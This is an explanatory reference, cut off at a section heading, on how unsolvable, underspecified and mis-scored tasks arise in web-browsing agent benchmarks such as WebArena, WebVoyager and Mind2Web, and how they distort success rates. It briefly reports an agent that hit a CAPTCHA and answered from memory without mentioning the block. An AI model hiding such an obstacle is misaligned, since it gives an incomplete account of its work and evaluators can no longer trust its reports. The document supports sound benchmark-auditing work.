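# Unsolvable and underspecified tasks in web-browsing agent benchmarks: how they are found and how they distort scores

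## What a web-browsing benchmark task consists of and when it counts as solvable

A web-browsing agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out instructions on websites. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, shows it the current page and turns its replies into clicks, typing and scrolling. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and usually report a success rate, the percentage of tasks that the agent completed.

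Some of those tasks are broken. One is to find a hotel room for dates that have passed. Another is to find the "best" product, with no criterion for "best", and a third has a wrong stored answer. Even a very good agent will fail many such tasks, and the success rate counts these failures the same as the agent's real mistakes. Separating the two requires knowing what a task consists of and what makes it solvable, and solvability is harder to define than it looks.

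### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on broken tasks comes from three groups of benchmarks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks for websites that evaluators host on their own machines: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. It uses copies instead of real sites to avoid unannounced changes and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The paper's best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks.

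*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the live web, with 643 tasks on 15 sites such as Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. GPT-4 Turbo generated most of the tasks from examples, and the researchers checked by hand that the answers could be found.

The older *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, but stores them as saved pages with one recorded sequence of actions per task, so an agent can only try to predict the next recorded step. Later projects moved to the live web. *WebCanvas* (2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, which scores an agent on "key nodes", the steps that every successful route must include. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) consists of long information-gathering tasks whose answers change over time. WebVoyager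 and Online-Mind2Web are still in use, and the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) gives results on both.

### The parts of a task

The instruction is only one of a task's five parts, and a problem with any of the other four can break the task.

In a WebArena task that asks for the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders, that request is the instruction. The starting state is the page where the agent begins, the account that is logged in, and the data the site holds at that moment. WebArena comes with scripts that reset the data to the same state each time, which benchmark designers can't do on a live site such as Amazon.

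A task also includes the agent's tools, meaning the actions it can take and what it sees. In WebArena an agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address. It sees the page as raw HTML, as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page's text and controls. He and colleagues gave their agent screenshots with numbered buttons and links, a single tab and at most 15 steps. For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues started each run at a given address and told agents not to use Google Search. These choices affect the score. When the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Online-Mind2Web with two different harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks in one and 36.7% in the other.

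The last two parts are the answer key and the checker. For the cancelled orders, the key is "Samantha Jones", and the checker passes only an answer identical to it. Zhou and colleagues used looser checkers for other tasks. One passes any answer that contains the key. Another uses a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the key, so that "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both count. When the instruction is to change something, such as posting a question in the forum's New York section, a program looks up the latest post and checks its address and text.

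Tasks on live sites often can't have a fixed answer key, because prices change and many questions have several good answers. He et al. could list all the right answers, in a reasonably stable form, for only 22.3% of the WebVoyager tasks. For the rest, the stored answer is only one possible answer, so they relied on human judges. They also tested GPT-4V as a substitute. It judged each attempt from the instruction, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and agreed with the humans 85.3% of the time.

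### Solvable with what, from where, and when

A task is solvable if some agent could complete it with the given tools, network, account and date, all of which must be specified for the term to have meaning.

The simplest case of an unsolvable task is one that requires an action the agent doesn't have. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested ten agents on 65 artificial websites where some tasks require dragging an object across the page. One agent, Fara-7B, has no drag action among its released actions, so it scored 0% on dragging, as even a far more capable model would have with the same actions. A step limit can also make a task unsolvable, since a task that takes 20 actions can't be completed under a cap of 15 but can be under a cap of 100. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which audits tasks for command-line agents, calls the minimum requirement a "feasibility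 floor", meaning that a known-correct solution and the checker must both run reliably within the benchmark's budget.

The network is a less obvious factor, and the best example is the Cambridge Dictionary. He and colleagues excluded sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA but kept the Cambridge Dictionary, so presumably it let their agent in. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran the same benchmark in 2026, the site met their browser with a bot check on nearly every visit. The agent reported the check at the end of 93% of its 86 runs there, compared with 2.4% or less on each of the other 14 sites. *Best-of-Q* (2026) also records a CAPTCHA on the Cambridge Dictionary during its runs. The first two studies used different networks and were two years apart, so one can't tell how much each difference contributed, but neither the wording of the tasks nor the agent's skill was the cause.

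Teams also respond to access blocks in different ways, which changes what they measure. Pham-Dinh and colleagues did not try to get past bot checks. The *Surfer 2* (2025) team did, by routing traffic through changing addresses. It also moved every task that depended on Google to Bing, which strictly speaking made it a different task.

Whether a task is solvable can depend on the agent's account and on the date. An ordinary shopper's account shows only that shopper's orders, so the question about cancelled orders needs an administrator's login. *Agent-E* (2024) cites a WebVoyager task to find a hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024. The task became unsolvable after New Year because booking sites don't offer rooms for past dates.

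A single correct run shows that a task is solvable in that setup, but even a hundred failed runs don't show that it is unsolvable, because the attempts may just have been weak. The same is true of human failures. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of WebArena tasks. Zhou and colleagues looked at the recordings and traced half of the failures to misread instructions (such as giving a distance when the question was about travel time), incomplete answers and half-finished work. The other half were worse mistakes, so the students' failure rate can't be read as the share of tasks that nobody could do.

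### One shopping task, altered four ways

Suppose an online shop sells kettles, and the instruction is to find the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and give its price. The right answer is $24.99. The answer key also lists $24.99, and the checker compares the agent's answer with the key.

The task would be harder if the shop had no filter for capacity, the kettles filled six pages of results, and some manufacturers gave the volume in US fluid ounces. The agent would then have to work out that 51 ounces is enough and 50 is not. Many agents would get this wrong, but a patient person with a calculator would still arrive at $24.99, so the task is still solvable and suitable for a benchmark.

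Suppose instead that the shop stops listing capacities, or shows prices only to members and the agent has no account. The agent could then get the right answer only by guessing. Such a task is unsolvable, meaning that no agent can complete it with the given tools, network, account and date.

The task becomes underspecified if the shop stays the same but the instruction changes to "find the best large kettle and give its price", and the answer key still accepts only $24.99. One agent might choose the kettle over 1.5 litres with the highest customer rating, while another might choose the best seller over 1.7 litres. Both readings are reasonable, and the vague instruction would do no harm if the checker accepted every sensible reading.

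In the last version, the shop and the original instruction are both fine, but the person who wrote the answer key overlooked a kettle on page six and stored $27.99. An agent that finds the correct price fails (a false failure), and one that makes the same mistake passes (a false pass). A correct answer also fails if the key is right but the checker requires an exact character match and rejects "24.99 USD". A task with either fault is mis-scored. Mind2Web's original design produces many false failures because an agent that reaches the goal by an unrecorded route is marked as failing.

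The term "broken task" covers unsolvable, underspecified and mis-scored tasks, but not hard ones. All four kinds can appear in the results file as a fail, so auditors have to open the recordings to tell them apart. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 failed runs into agent failures, wrong verdicts, broken tasks and cases where there is too little evidence to decide.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a workable rule for separating hard tasks from broken ones, which is to look for a gap between what the instruction says and what the checker requires. If the agent ignores a stated requirement or runs out of time because of a wasteful strategy, the error is the agent's. If the agent would have to guess what the checker requires, the task is at fault, even when the agent also made mistakes. The rule catches underspecified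 tasks well, but it is less help when a site has removed a page, because the instruction and the checker still agree.

Xue and colleagues sorted tasks in a similar way when they assembled Online-Mind2Web, discarding ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked and tasks on sites with strong bot protection. In this report's terms, the first group is underspecified and the other two are unsolvable. The researchers don't list wrong answer keys, and their automatic judge grades from the instruction, the actions and the screenshots rather than a stored answer, so its errors don't come from a wrong key. It agrees with human graders around 85% of the time.

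A task whose request cannot be fulfilled still counts as solvable if there is a correct response to it. For example, WebArena includes a request for the phone number of a shop that lists none, and the correct response is to say that no number is listed.

### Task validity and outcome validity

The most widely cited attempt to turn all this into a standard is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from July 2025. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, start from two requirements. Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the verdict truly indicates whether the agent succeeded. Write C for having the ability, S for completing the task and V for a "pass" from the checker, and a sound benchmark needs

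C ⇔ S and S ⇔ V.

An agent should complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the evaluator should pass the agent if and only if it completes the task. Each condition can fail in two ways. If an agent has the ability and still cannot complete the task, the task is impossible. If an agent completes the task without the ability, the task has a shortcut. Marking a completed task as failed is a false failure, and marking an uncompleted task as passed is a false pass.

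Shortcuts in tasks are easy to overlook because people don't complain when a task is too easy. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without taking any further steps on the website. It succeeded at 51 of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. Those tasks are solvable, but completing them is weak evidence that an agent can navigate a website.

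The "if and only if" requirement is too strict to apply literally, because ability comes in degrees and a capable agent sometimes misclicks. It works better as a checklist, which is how Zhu and colleagues use it. They collected the benchmarks that eight AI companies had cited for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, added prize-winning ones from academic conferences, and narrowed these to 17 widely used benchmarks for agents. They based the checklist on those benchmarks, known bugs and their own experience of building benchmarks, and grouped its items under task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Then they graded ten of the 17, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

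Those shares sound worse than they are, because a benchmark is counted among the seven if it misses a single item, and many items are precautions. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, counts as flawed in task validity because its instructions don't give software versions. The shares measure missing safeguards, so they don't show how many tasks are broken. They can also miss real flaws. The paper's own example of failed task validity is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, yet τ-bench satisfies all ten task-validity items in the detailed grading.

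WebArena, the only one of the ten benchmarks devoted to web browsing, satisfies four of the ten task-validity items, the fewest of any. The graders noted that limits on how often an agent may load the forum's pages can lock it out partway through a task. They also found that nothing guarantees the annotators' answers are right, that no one fully tested the instructions for ambiguity, and that no automatic solver shows each task can be done. WebArena satisfies five of the ten outcome-validity items, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that its lenient checking inflates scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

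The checklist's headings don't exactly match the three kinds of broken task. Wrong answer keys, for example, come under task validity in the checklist but under mis-scoring in this reference. This is mostly a difference in classification. A bigger difficulty for web benchmarks is the item requiring an environment frozen on the day of release, with a warning against relying on websites that keep changing. WebVoyager, which was among the 17 benchmarks but not the ten that were graded, could not have met that item, and neither could Online-Mind2Web. Their designers deliberately chose live sites because those are the sites people use.

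## Websites that change and remove what a task asks for

Companies redesign their websites, drop products and change prices, so a task on a live site can stop working even if nobody has changed its instruction, answer key or checker.

WebVoyager (He et al.) gives the example of a request for the cost of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon, which its agent answered with $30.99. If Amazon raises the price, an agent can still find the right answer, but an answer key with the old price will mis-score the task. If Amazon stops selling the plan, the task becomes unsolvable. Updating the answer key would fix the first problem but not the second, so the two need different treatment, though published counts often combine them.

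### How a working task goes out of date

Expired dates are the easiest cause to predict, and they affect other tasks besides the Bali hotel search. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found fixed dates in more than 75, or about 12%.

Evaluators usually replace dates that have passed with future ones. This makes the task solvable again but can change how hard it is. If an agent has to click through a calendar month by month, booking a stay eight months away takes more steps than booking one three weeks away. Akkil and colleagues use templates that set the date a fixed number of days ahead, but they found that many other teams don't explain how they chose new dates.

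Some tasks depend on the time without naming a date. One WebVoyager task asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not open 24 hours. The task never expires, but a stored list of locksmiths that is right at noon may be wrong at nine in the evening.

A site can also remove what a task asks for. Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source web agent, keeps a list of WebVoyager tasks that can't be fixed by updating their dates. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reports that Apple showed no prices for certain products in the WebVoyager tasks, and that no recipe met a request for chocolate chip cookies. He and colleagues had checked that the answers were on the sites, so these pages probably changed afterwards.

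The Apple Vision Pro task is less clear-cut. It asks the agent to check apple.com for when the headset will be released, but Apple released it in February 2024. Skyvern, another browser-agent company, dropped the task in 2025, along with seven others whose results were no longer valid. An agent could still reply that the headset is already on sale, or find the release date in an old announcement, and either answer would be sensible. Whether the task is unsolvable or only mis-scored depends on which answers the checker accepts.

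Removing a website feature can make a task unsolvable even if all the products stay. In another example from He and colleagues, the agent must find which Apple store near zip code 90038 has a particular iPad cover ready for pickup. If Apple took the pickup checker off its site, the agent could not find out. Other features only save time. In a Mind2Web-Live task from *WebCanvas*, the agent must find a SoundCloud track by Ricky Kej that is 2 to 10 minutes long and from the past year. Without search filters, an agent could still open the tracks one by one, as long as their pages showed dates and lengths. The task would be harder, but unsolvable only under a tight step limit.

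Links break when a site reorganises its menus, so the old chain of clicks no longer leads to the page with the answer, even though that page still exists. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tested for this when building Parallel WebBench, a benchmark made partly from older web questions. For each step in a proposed route, a program collected every link on one page and looked for the address of the next. If the address was missing, the program searched up to three links deep for another route.

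When a route through a website breaks, an agent can often use the site's search box instead, so the break has little effect on the score if the benchmark checks only the answer. It matters more in Mind2Web-Live, which checks for required steps along the way. The designers preferred to identify these steps by web address, because a new page layout is less likely to change addresses than the positions of buttons. But if the site does change its addresses, an agent can do everything right and still be marked as missing a required step.

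Finally, the data behind the answer can change while the site still works. A minority of WebVoyager tasks have a complete list of right answers, and He and colleagues considered even those lists stable only in the short term.

### What the decay looks like in a run

An unsolvable task tends to produce a long run in which the agent searches, rewords the search, goes back, and eventually runs out of steps or reports that it found nothing. The agent may also substitute something similar, such as the same weekend next year, and a lenient judge may accept it. WebVoyager's tasks often don't require the agent to stay on the starting site, as Akkil and colleagues point out, so an agent that finds no price on Apple's site can take one from another shop.

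When only the answer key is out of date, the agent reaches the right page and reports the current value, but is marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the key. An auditor who opens the recording can usually spot the error, because the answer matches the last screenshot.

False passes are harder to notice. One WebVoyager task is to find the current world record in the men's 100 metres, which a language model can probably give from its training data. If someone broke the record and nobody updated the answer key, an agent that gave the old time from memory would pass and one that looked up the new time would fail.

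*EverydayBench* (2026) nearly isolates the effect of stale answers on scores. The benchmark has 77 research and planning tasks on the live web, and a language model acting as judge checks the agent's claims against the current version of the pages the agent cites. The researchers stored a set of runs covering all 77 tasks and had the judge score them again later. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The answers were identical each time, and when the judge scored one set of runs five times, the results stayed within a single percentage point, so nearly all of the drop must come from changes on the web.

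The researchers also had three agents attempt the tasks afresh, 30 days apart, and those scores showed no systematic decline. The tasks were still about as solvable as before, but month-old answers to them had become outdated. A month-old answer key would be outdated in much the same way. The 7.6-point drop doesn't measure the share of keys that would be wrong, because each score averages several parts of a long answer.

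WebVoyager seems to have aged in a similar way over more than two years. In May 2026 an evaluation lab ran four agents on it for TinyFish, whose own agent came first. Le writes in the company's post about the results, *#1 on WebVoyager*, that the lab removed only two tasks as untestable but patched 101 of the remaining 641 because their reference answers were stale. The post doesn't break down the patches. Many WebVoyager tasks include old dates, so some of the 101 were probably unsolvable until the lab changed their instructions as well as their reference answers.

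### How many tasks had decayed

For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues audited 650 random tasks from the original Mind2Web, which dates from 2023, and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference paths. An invalid task can no longer be completed, for instance because the site removed a feature. If only the reference path is outdated, the recorded clicks no longer match the site, but an agent may still reach the goal another way. The paper doesn't report the two groups separately, so the share of unsolvable tasks could be far lower than 47%.

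The decay doesn't affect the original Mind2Web, which uses saved pages, but it does affect the tasks when researchers move them to the live web. Xue and colleagues kept 167 of the original tasks and rewrote 24 to make them solvable or clearer. They took another 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones.

*WebCanvas* had earlier run a similar check on Mind2Web tasks, about a year after that benchmark's release. It left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, sampled 780 of the rest, and tried them on the live sites. Of these, 96 (12%) had expired. It discarded another 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or the required steps were hard to define, and kept the remaining 542, rewording 51 of them.

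The 12% is a better measure of decay than the 31% that results from adding the 142 vague tasks to the 96, because a vague instruction was most likely vague from the start. The 12% is still too low for Mind2Web as a whole, because the team had already removed the dated tasks. That is one reason it is so much lower than the 47% found by Xue and colleagues, who sampled from the full dataset. They also sampled later and counted outdated paths. The two papers don't show how much each difference contributed.

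Parallel WebBench gives the most detailed breakdown, but it is the hardest to interpret as a measure of decay. The researchers started with 13,579 older questions, kept the 3,099 in English, and had an automated agent check each one against the live web.

| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path and answer verified | 612 | 20% |
| Source verified, path broken | 1,289 | 42% |
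| Verification failed | 1,198 | 39% |

The middle row shows why a task shouldn't be counted as lost just because its path is broken. The researchers rebuilt working paths for more than half of those questions (717 of 1,289) and took new answers from the pages instead of relying on the old ones.

The 1,198 failures don't all have the same cause. The content may be gone, the question may have been faulty from the start, or the checking agent may have failed to find the page. When people checked a separate set of newly generated questions by hand, removed or stale content was only one of six reasons for calling a question unanswerable. Others were a wrong starting address and a subjective answer.

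The researchers processed the questions in two batches of nearly equal size, and the failure rate was 48% in one and 29% in the other. Unless the batches came from different sites or periods, ordinary changes on the web would be unlikely to produce such a gap, so something about the questions or the checking must account for part of the result.

### Whether there is a yearly rate

To measure how often website changes make tasks unsolvable, researchers would have to check the same tasks repeatedly over a long period. *TimeWarp* (2026) calls this kind of benchmarking "essentially, impractical", because meaningful changes on websites take so long. Two maintenance records come closest to providing such a measurement.

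*WebCanvas* followed its 542 tasks for three months, replaying the recorded actions and checking the results by hand. Seven tasks expired, and the recorded steps for 11 more changed. At that rate, about 5% of the tasks would expire in a year, but with only seven cases the yearly rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 11%. The tasks were also unusually durable, since none included a date and all had just passed a check when the three months began.

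The other record is the update log of *Online-Mind2Web*, which came out in April 2025. Its maintainers updated 36 of the 300 tasks on November 3, 2025, and 10 more by January 2, 2026. That is 15% in nine months, or about 20% a year. This figure includes tasks on sites with CAPTCHAs, so it covers more than vanished content. The November update also followed feedback from users, so its date doesn't show when the tasks broke. Three of the 36 had already needed an update in April. The maintainers try to keep each new task on the same website as the old one, so these repeat updates may mean that some sites are poorly suited to lasting tasks.

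WebVoyager is the most widely reused of these benchmarks, but the number of tasks that teams remove from it can't be used to estimate how quickly its tasks go out of date. Browser Use removed 55 tasks, Skyvern removed 8 in 2025, and the lab that worked for TinyFish removed 2 in 2026. The counts should have risen over time if they measured this decay, but they fell, probably because the teams differed in how willing they were to repair tasks instead of removing them.

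A reasonable guess is that around 5% of carefully checked tasks without dates will need replacing each year, and maintainers of a broader live benchmark should expect to replace more. These estimates don't apply to hotel and flight searches with fixed dates, all of which expire when those dates pass.

Without a reliable estimate of how fast tasks decay, nobody can correct an old score for the decay since then. *RMSWeb* (2026) instead runs all the models it compares within the same time window. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses tasks designed to depend as little as possible on the date or on any single website. It also lists the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks for which its checkers rely on data taken from websites, and its designers have committed to checking these by hand at regular intervals.

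## Information that the agent's tools, network or account cannot reach

An agent may be unable to read a page that is online and up to date. The site may refuse connections from the agent's network, or the answer may appear only in an image that the agent never receives. A person with an ordinary browser might finish the same task in a minute, so people who check tasks by hand can easily miss the problem.

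Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, gives the fullest count of such cases. Han built an agent for the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a competition on live websites. Each agent starts at a given address, works through the site's own pages and returns one answer. Han's agent came second. During development, Han ran many versions of it on 100 public tasks and sorted the tasks by their best result in any run:

| Best result in any run | Tasks |
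|---|---|
| Answered correctly | about 55 |
| Site unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
| Answer key outdated or based on a different definition | 13 |
| Structural obstacle: image-grid CAPTCHA, controls drawn on a canvas, answer that needs a typed address or spans several pages | 6 |
| Capability gap with an embedded frame, chart or control | about 4 |
| Agent didn't find the path or made a wrong decision | 3 |

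The counts are approximate, and some tasks belong in more than one row. Only about seven tasks failed because of the agent's shortcomings, compared with roughly 35 in the three rows above them. The 13 tasks with bad answer keys are mis-scored, which is unrelated to access. The six structural cases are mixed, because a better agent could presumably collect an answer from several pages, and Han also mentions canvas controls among the capability gaps. The clearest cases of unsolvable tasks are the 16 whose sites were unreachable from one particular network.

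### Access blocks

Pham-Dinh and colleagues measured how often each site blocked their agent. They ran two versions of the agent on all of WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web and counted the runs whose final answer reported a CAPTCHA, a denied request or some other bot check. The 93% figure for the Cambridge Dictionary comes from this count. On Online-Mind2Web, nine sites blocked at least half of the runs on them, and these sites account for 20 of the 300 tasks.

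| Site | Tasks | Runs that ended at a block |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Drugs.com | 8 | 9 of 16 |
| Target | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| BoardGameGeek, CVS, Kaggle, SourceForge, Uniqlo | 1 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Phys.org | 1 | 1 of 2 |

Most of these sites had only two runs each, which is weak evidence. Drugs.com let the agent through in seven of 16 runs, so its eight tasks were sometimes solvable even from this network.

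How often sites block an agent also depends on how the evaluator schedules the runs. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed more bot checks when they sent more requests from one network address, so they ran one Online-Mind2Web task at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next. A team that opened many browsers on the same site at once would probably be blocked more often, even with the same agent. Only 5 of the 560 runs on sites outside the table had a reported block, all on Apartments.com.

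This method misses any run in which the agent is blocked and doesn't mention it. An early version of Han's agent hit a CAPTCHA and answered from memory without mentioning the block. If the remembered answer is right and the checker looks only at the answer, the run passes and the score doesn't show that the agent was blocked.

Benchmarks that host their own websites avoid most bot checks, but the agent still has to be able to connect. For *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 532 laborious tasks on four of WebArena's sites and wanted to test OpenAI's Operator on them. Operator couldn't establish a secure connection to the sites, so every task was unsolvable for it, although other agents could connect.

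### Region, language and log-ins

An agent that can reach a site may still see a different version from the one the task's author saw. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN's homepage shows or hides sports such as ice hockey depending on the visitor's location. Amazon changes its language by region, and sites in the European Union may put a cookie banner in front of the page.

Most of these differences probably make a task harder without making it unsolvable. An agent can dismiss a cookie banner or look for hockey scores through ESPN's menus. Akkil and colleagues don't count how many tasks become impossible outside a given country, but they recommend running everything from an address in the United States so that agents at least see the same pages.

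There is much less evidence about log-ins, largely because designers of live benchmarks avoid them, as WebVoyager's did. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues counted access blocks, they ignored CAPTCHAs at the log-in or sign-up step because the task might not need an account. Their figures are therefore of little use for judging tasks that do need one.

On their own artificial websites, the annotators set which account is logged in when a task begins, and two-factor codes arrive in a simulated mailbox that the agent can open. On a real site, the code might go to someone's phone, so an agent with the right password still could not log in.

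### What the agent can see

An accessibility tree and a screenshot of the same page each leave out some information. Miyai and colleagues labelled all their tasks by the format needed. They found that 451 are solvable with either, 69 need the text, and 12 need a screenshot.

In one of the text-only tasks, a product's rating looks like four out of five stars in the screenshot, or 80 out of 100, but the accessibility tree gives the true value, 78. On the shop's administration pages, an agent needs the screenshot instead, because a review's stars are icons and their number doesn't appear in the tree. Miyai and colleagues give agents the tree for every task and add a screenshot for the 12 that need it. Without those screenshots, about 2% of the benchmark would be unsolvable. An agent that saw only screenshots would be unable to solve 13%.

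Han's agent works from screenshots, which don't show some of the information on live sites. Some charts, for example, show a value only when the pointer rests on the right spot. The agent solved none of five tasks with such charts until Han gave it a hover action and corrected its misplaced clicks. It then solved four. Some dropdown menus cause a similar problem because the browser draws the list of options outside the page, where the screenshot doesn't capture it. In one run the agent clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up.

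Other sites disguise their numbers from programs. The page's text contains rare characters that only the site's own font draws as digits, so an agent reading the text gets nonsense where a person sees a normal number. On one site the disguised characters made up 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the task asked for.

### Missing actions

An agent may see the right control but be unable to operate it. The drag tests by Pham-Dinh and colleagues show that scores can be misleading here, because Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B both scored 0% for different reasons. Fara-7B has no drag action, while UI-TARS has one but failed to use it successfully, so its score reflects a lack of skill.

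A missing action makes a task unsolvable only if no other action can do the job. Pham-Dinh and colleagues describe Fara-7B's score of zero as "by construction", which fits the six signature-drawing tasks better than the 11 slider tasks. Agents that set a slider exactly often used the arrow keys or typed the value, and the sliders also accept a click on the track. A more resourceful agent with Fara-7B's actions might therefore have passed some of the slider tasks.

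The same caution applies when agents with different available actions run on the same benchmark. Miyai and colleagues used both the BrowserGym agent and AgentOccam. The BrowserGym agent can hover, choose from dropdowns, switch tabs and go to any address, but AgentOccam has none of these actions. One of their hints for the shopping site is to hover over the top menu to see the subcategories. AgentOccam can't do this, though it may be able to reach the same pages by clicking.

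Evaluators sometimes remove an action on purpose. An early version of Han's agent could type web addresses, and did so 692 times over 70 tasks. It queried data services directly in 18 tasks and visited search engines in 21, and such shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers. Han removed the action because the competition required agents to use the site's own interface. Tasks whose answers could be reached only by typing an address then became unsolvable, and Han's table includes this among its structural obstacles.

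Faults in the harness can look just like missing actions. Han started from a template that placed every click at three quarters of its intended coordinates, because the harness gave the model a shrunken screenshot and didn't scale the model's coordinates back up. In the first full run, none of 1,312 clicks landed in the rightmost quarter or the bottom quarter of the screen. The version that corrected this raised the number of successes on a set of 24 tasks from 8 to 20, and Han attributes most of the gain to the correction.

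In another case, a chart embedded from a different website did not respond to the agent's clicks. No version of the agent had solved the task, even with 80 steps, until Han added a second way of delivering the click. The agent then finished in 25 steps. Anyone judging by the earlier failures alone would have called the task unsolvable.

### The search box on WebArena's map

The search on WebArena's map site, which runs on OpenStreetMap, can put information out of an agent's reach. Miyai and colleagues found that "cafe near NYU" returns results but "Starbucks near NYU" does not. The search needs a type of place, then the word "near", then a location. The Starbucks query fails because Starbucks is a brand, and "cafe close to NYU" fails because it lacks the word "near".

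An agent that works out the pattern can sometimes get around it, for instance by searching for cafes and looking for a Starbucks among them. Other quirks are harder to allow for. "CMU" and "Carnegie Mellon University" return slightly different locations, and results can also change with the part of the map on screen, so two agents that make the same reasonable search may get different answers.

One WebArena task asks for the addresses of all international airports within 30 km of the Carnegie Art Museum. The map has no practical way to search by distance, so agents named the airports from memory and were scored as having browsed successfully.

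Then, in April 2025, location searches on WebArena's map stopped returning results. Other WebArena users reported the same fault, and Miyai and colleagues left the map out of their benchmark, partly because of this fault and partly because of the older problems. By their count, 128 of WebArena's 812 tasks involve the map.

However, not all 128 should be counted as unsolvable for everyone. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues later ran WebArena-Lite, a subset of 154 tasks, their agents completed 14% to 24% of the 26 map tasks. Either location search worked in their copy, or the agents could do some of the tasks without it.

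### Search benchmarks with a fixed document collection

When a benchmark tests only whether an agent can find and combine facts, its designers can replace the live web with a stored set of documents. Every agent then searches the same material, with no bot checks or regional versions. But a question can't be solved by search if the set lacks a document it depends on, so somebody has to check that the necessary documents are included.

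In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for web pages to support the answers in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no sources. The researchers gave both to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked it to list each clue in the question with a page that supports it. It failed to do so for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because one or more of the listed pages wouldn't download.

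That left 1,005 questions for 14 student annotators, who spent over 400 hours on them. They had to mark the passage that supports each clue, then judge whether the documents were enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed, and the researchers put their documents into a collection of 100,195 documents, most of which are there as plausible distractions.

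BrowseComp-Plus also reports a direct test of whether its documents are sufficient to answer its questions. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents for a question, it answered 93.49% correctly, and people confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the rest. With an ordinary keyword search over the collection, the same model answered 14.58% correctly. An agent that fails on BrowseComp-Plus has therefore failed at searching or reasoning, unless the answer key is wrong or the search tool leaves out information the agent needs.

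In the main experiments, the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document (a few hundred words) to save money, which put some evidence out of the agent's reach. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer comes after that cutoff in every document that contains it. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.42% to 43.61%, though some of that gain may come from easier reading on other questions.

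Some of the 436 questions that Chen and colleagues dropped may be solvable, because a formatting error by o3 or a page that failed to download was enough to exclude a question. The remaining 830 are still in use, for example in *CORE* (2026), which keeps the collection unchanged. For *RIVO* (2026), four doctoral students checked the evidence for every question that the project retained, and the project then added 30,206 documents to the collection.

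A larger document collection doesn't necessarily make more questions solvable. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, tried to move the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that Nvidia assembled to train language models. They required evidence for every factual condition in a question and had AI agents look for other answers that might fit. If the agents couldn't find documents that ruled out one of these answers, the team held the question back.

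Only 80 questions remained, and 37 of them kept their original wording and answer. The collection is about 5,500 times the size of the first one, but nobody had built it around the questions. As with the earlier exclusions, some of the 750 excluded questions may be answerable from documents the agents failed to find.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also asked the 80 questions without any search tool. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of their three models, still answered 52.5% correctly. A strong model can get many questions right even when the collection lacks the evidence, so a high score does not reliably show that the collection is complete.

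### Stating the setup

A BrowseComp-Plus question can be answerable from one document collection but not another, so the collection is also part of the setup for search benchmarks. An "unsolvable" label should specify which part of the setup is responsible. For the Cambridge Dictionary, an accurate label would be "unsolvable in 2026 from this network, with a browser that doesn't evade bot checks". For a chart that shows its values on hover, the label should specify that the agent has no hover action.

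Published results rarely include enough detail to show whether an access problem caused a failure. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 evaluations on WebVoyager and could find the country where the agent was run for only three of them, two in India and one in the United States. Three evaluations included a statement that CAPTCHAs counted as failures, and only the two from India included both details. For the other nine, a reader who sees a failure on Amazon can't tell whether the site blocked the agent or showed it a different page.

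Lists of unsolvable tasks don't transfer well from one team to another. A team that used Pham-Dinh and colleagues' list of nine blocked sites would discard 20 tasks that its agent might be able to attempt, and it could still keep tasks on sites that block its network.

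## Instructions with several readings and checkers that reject right answers

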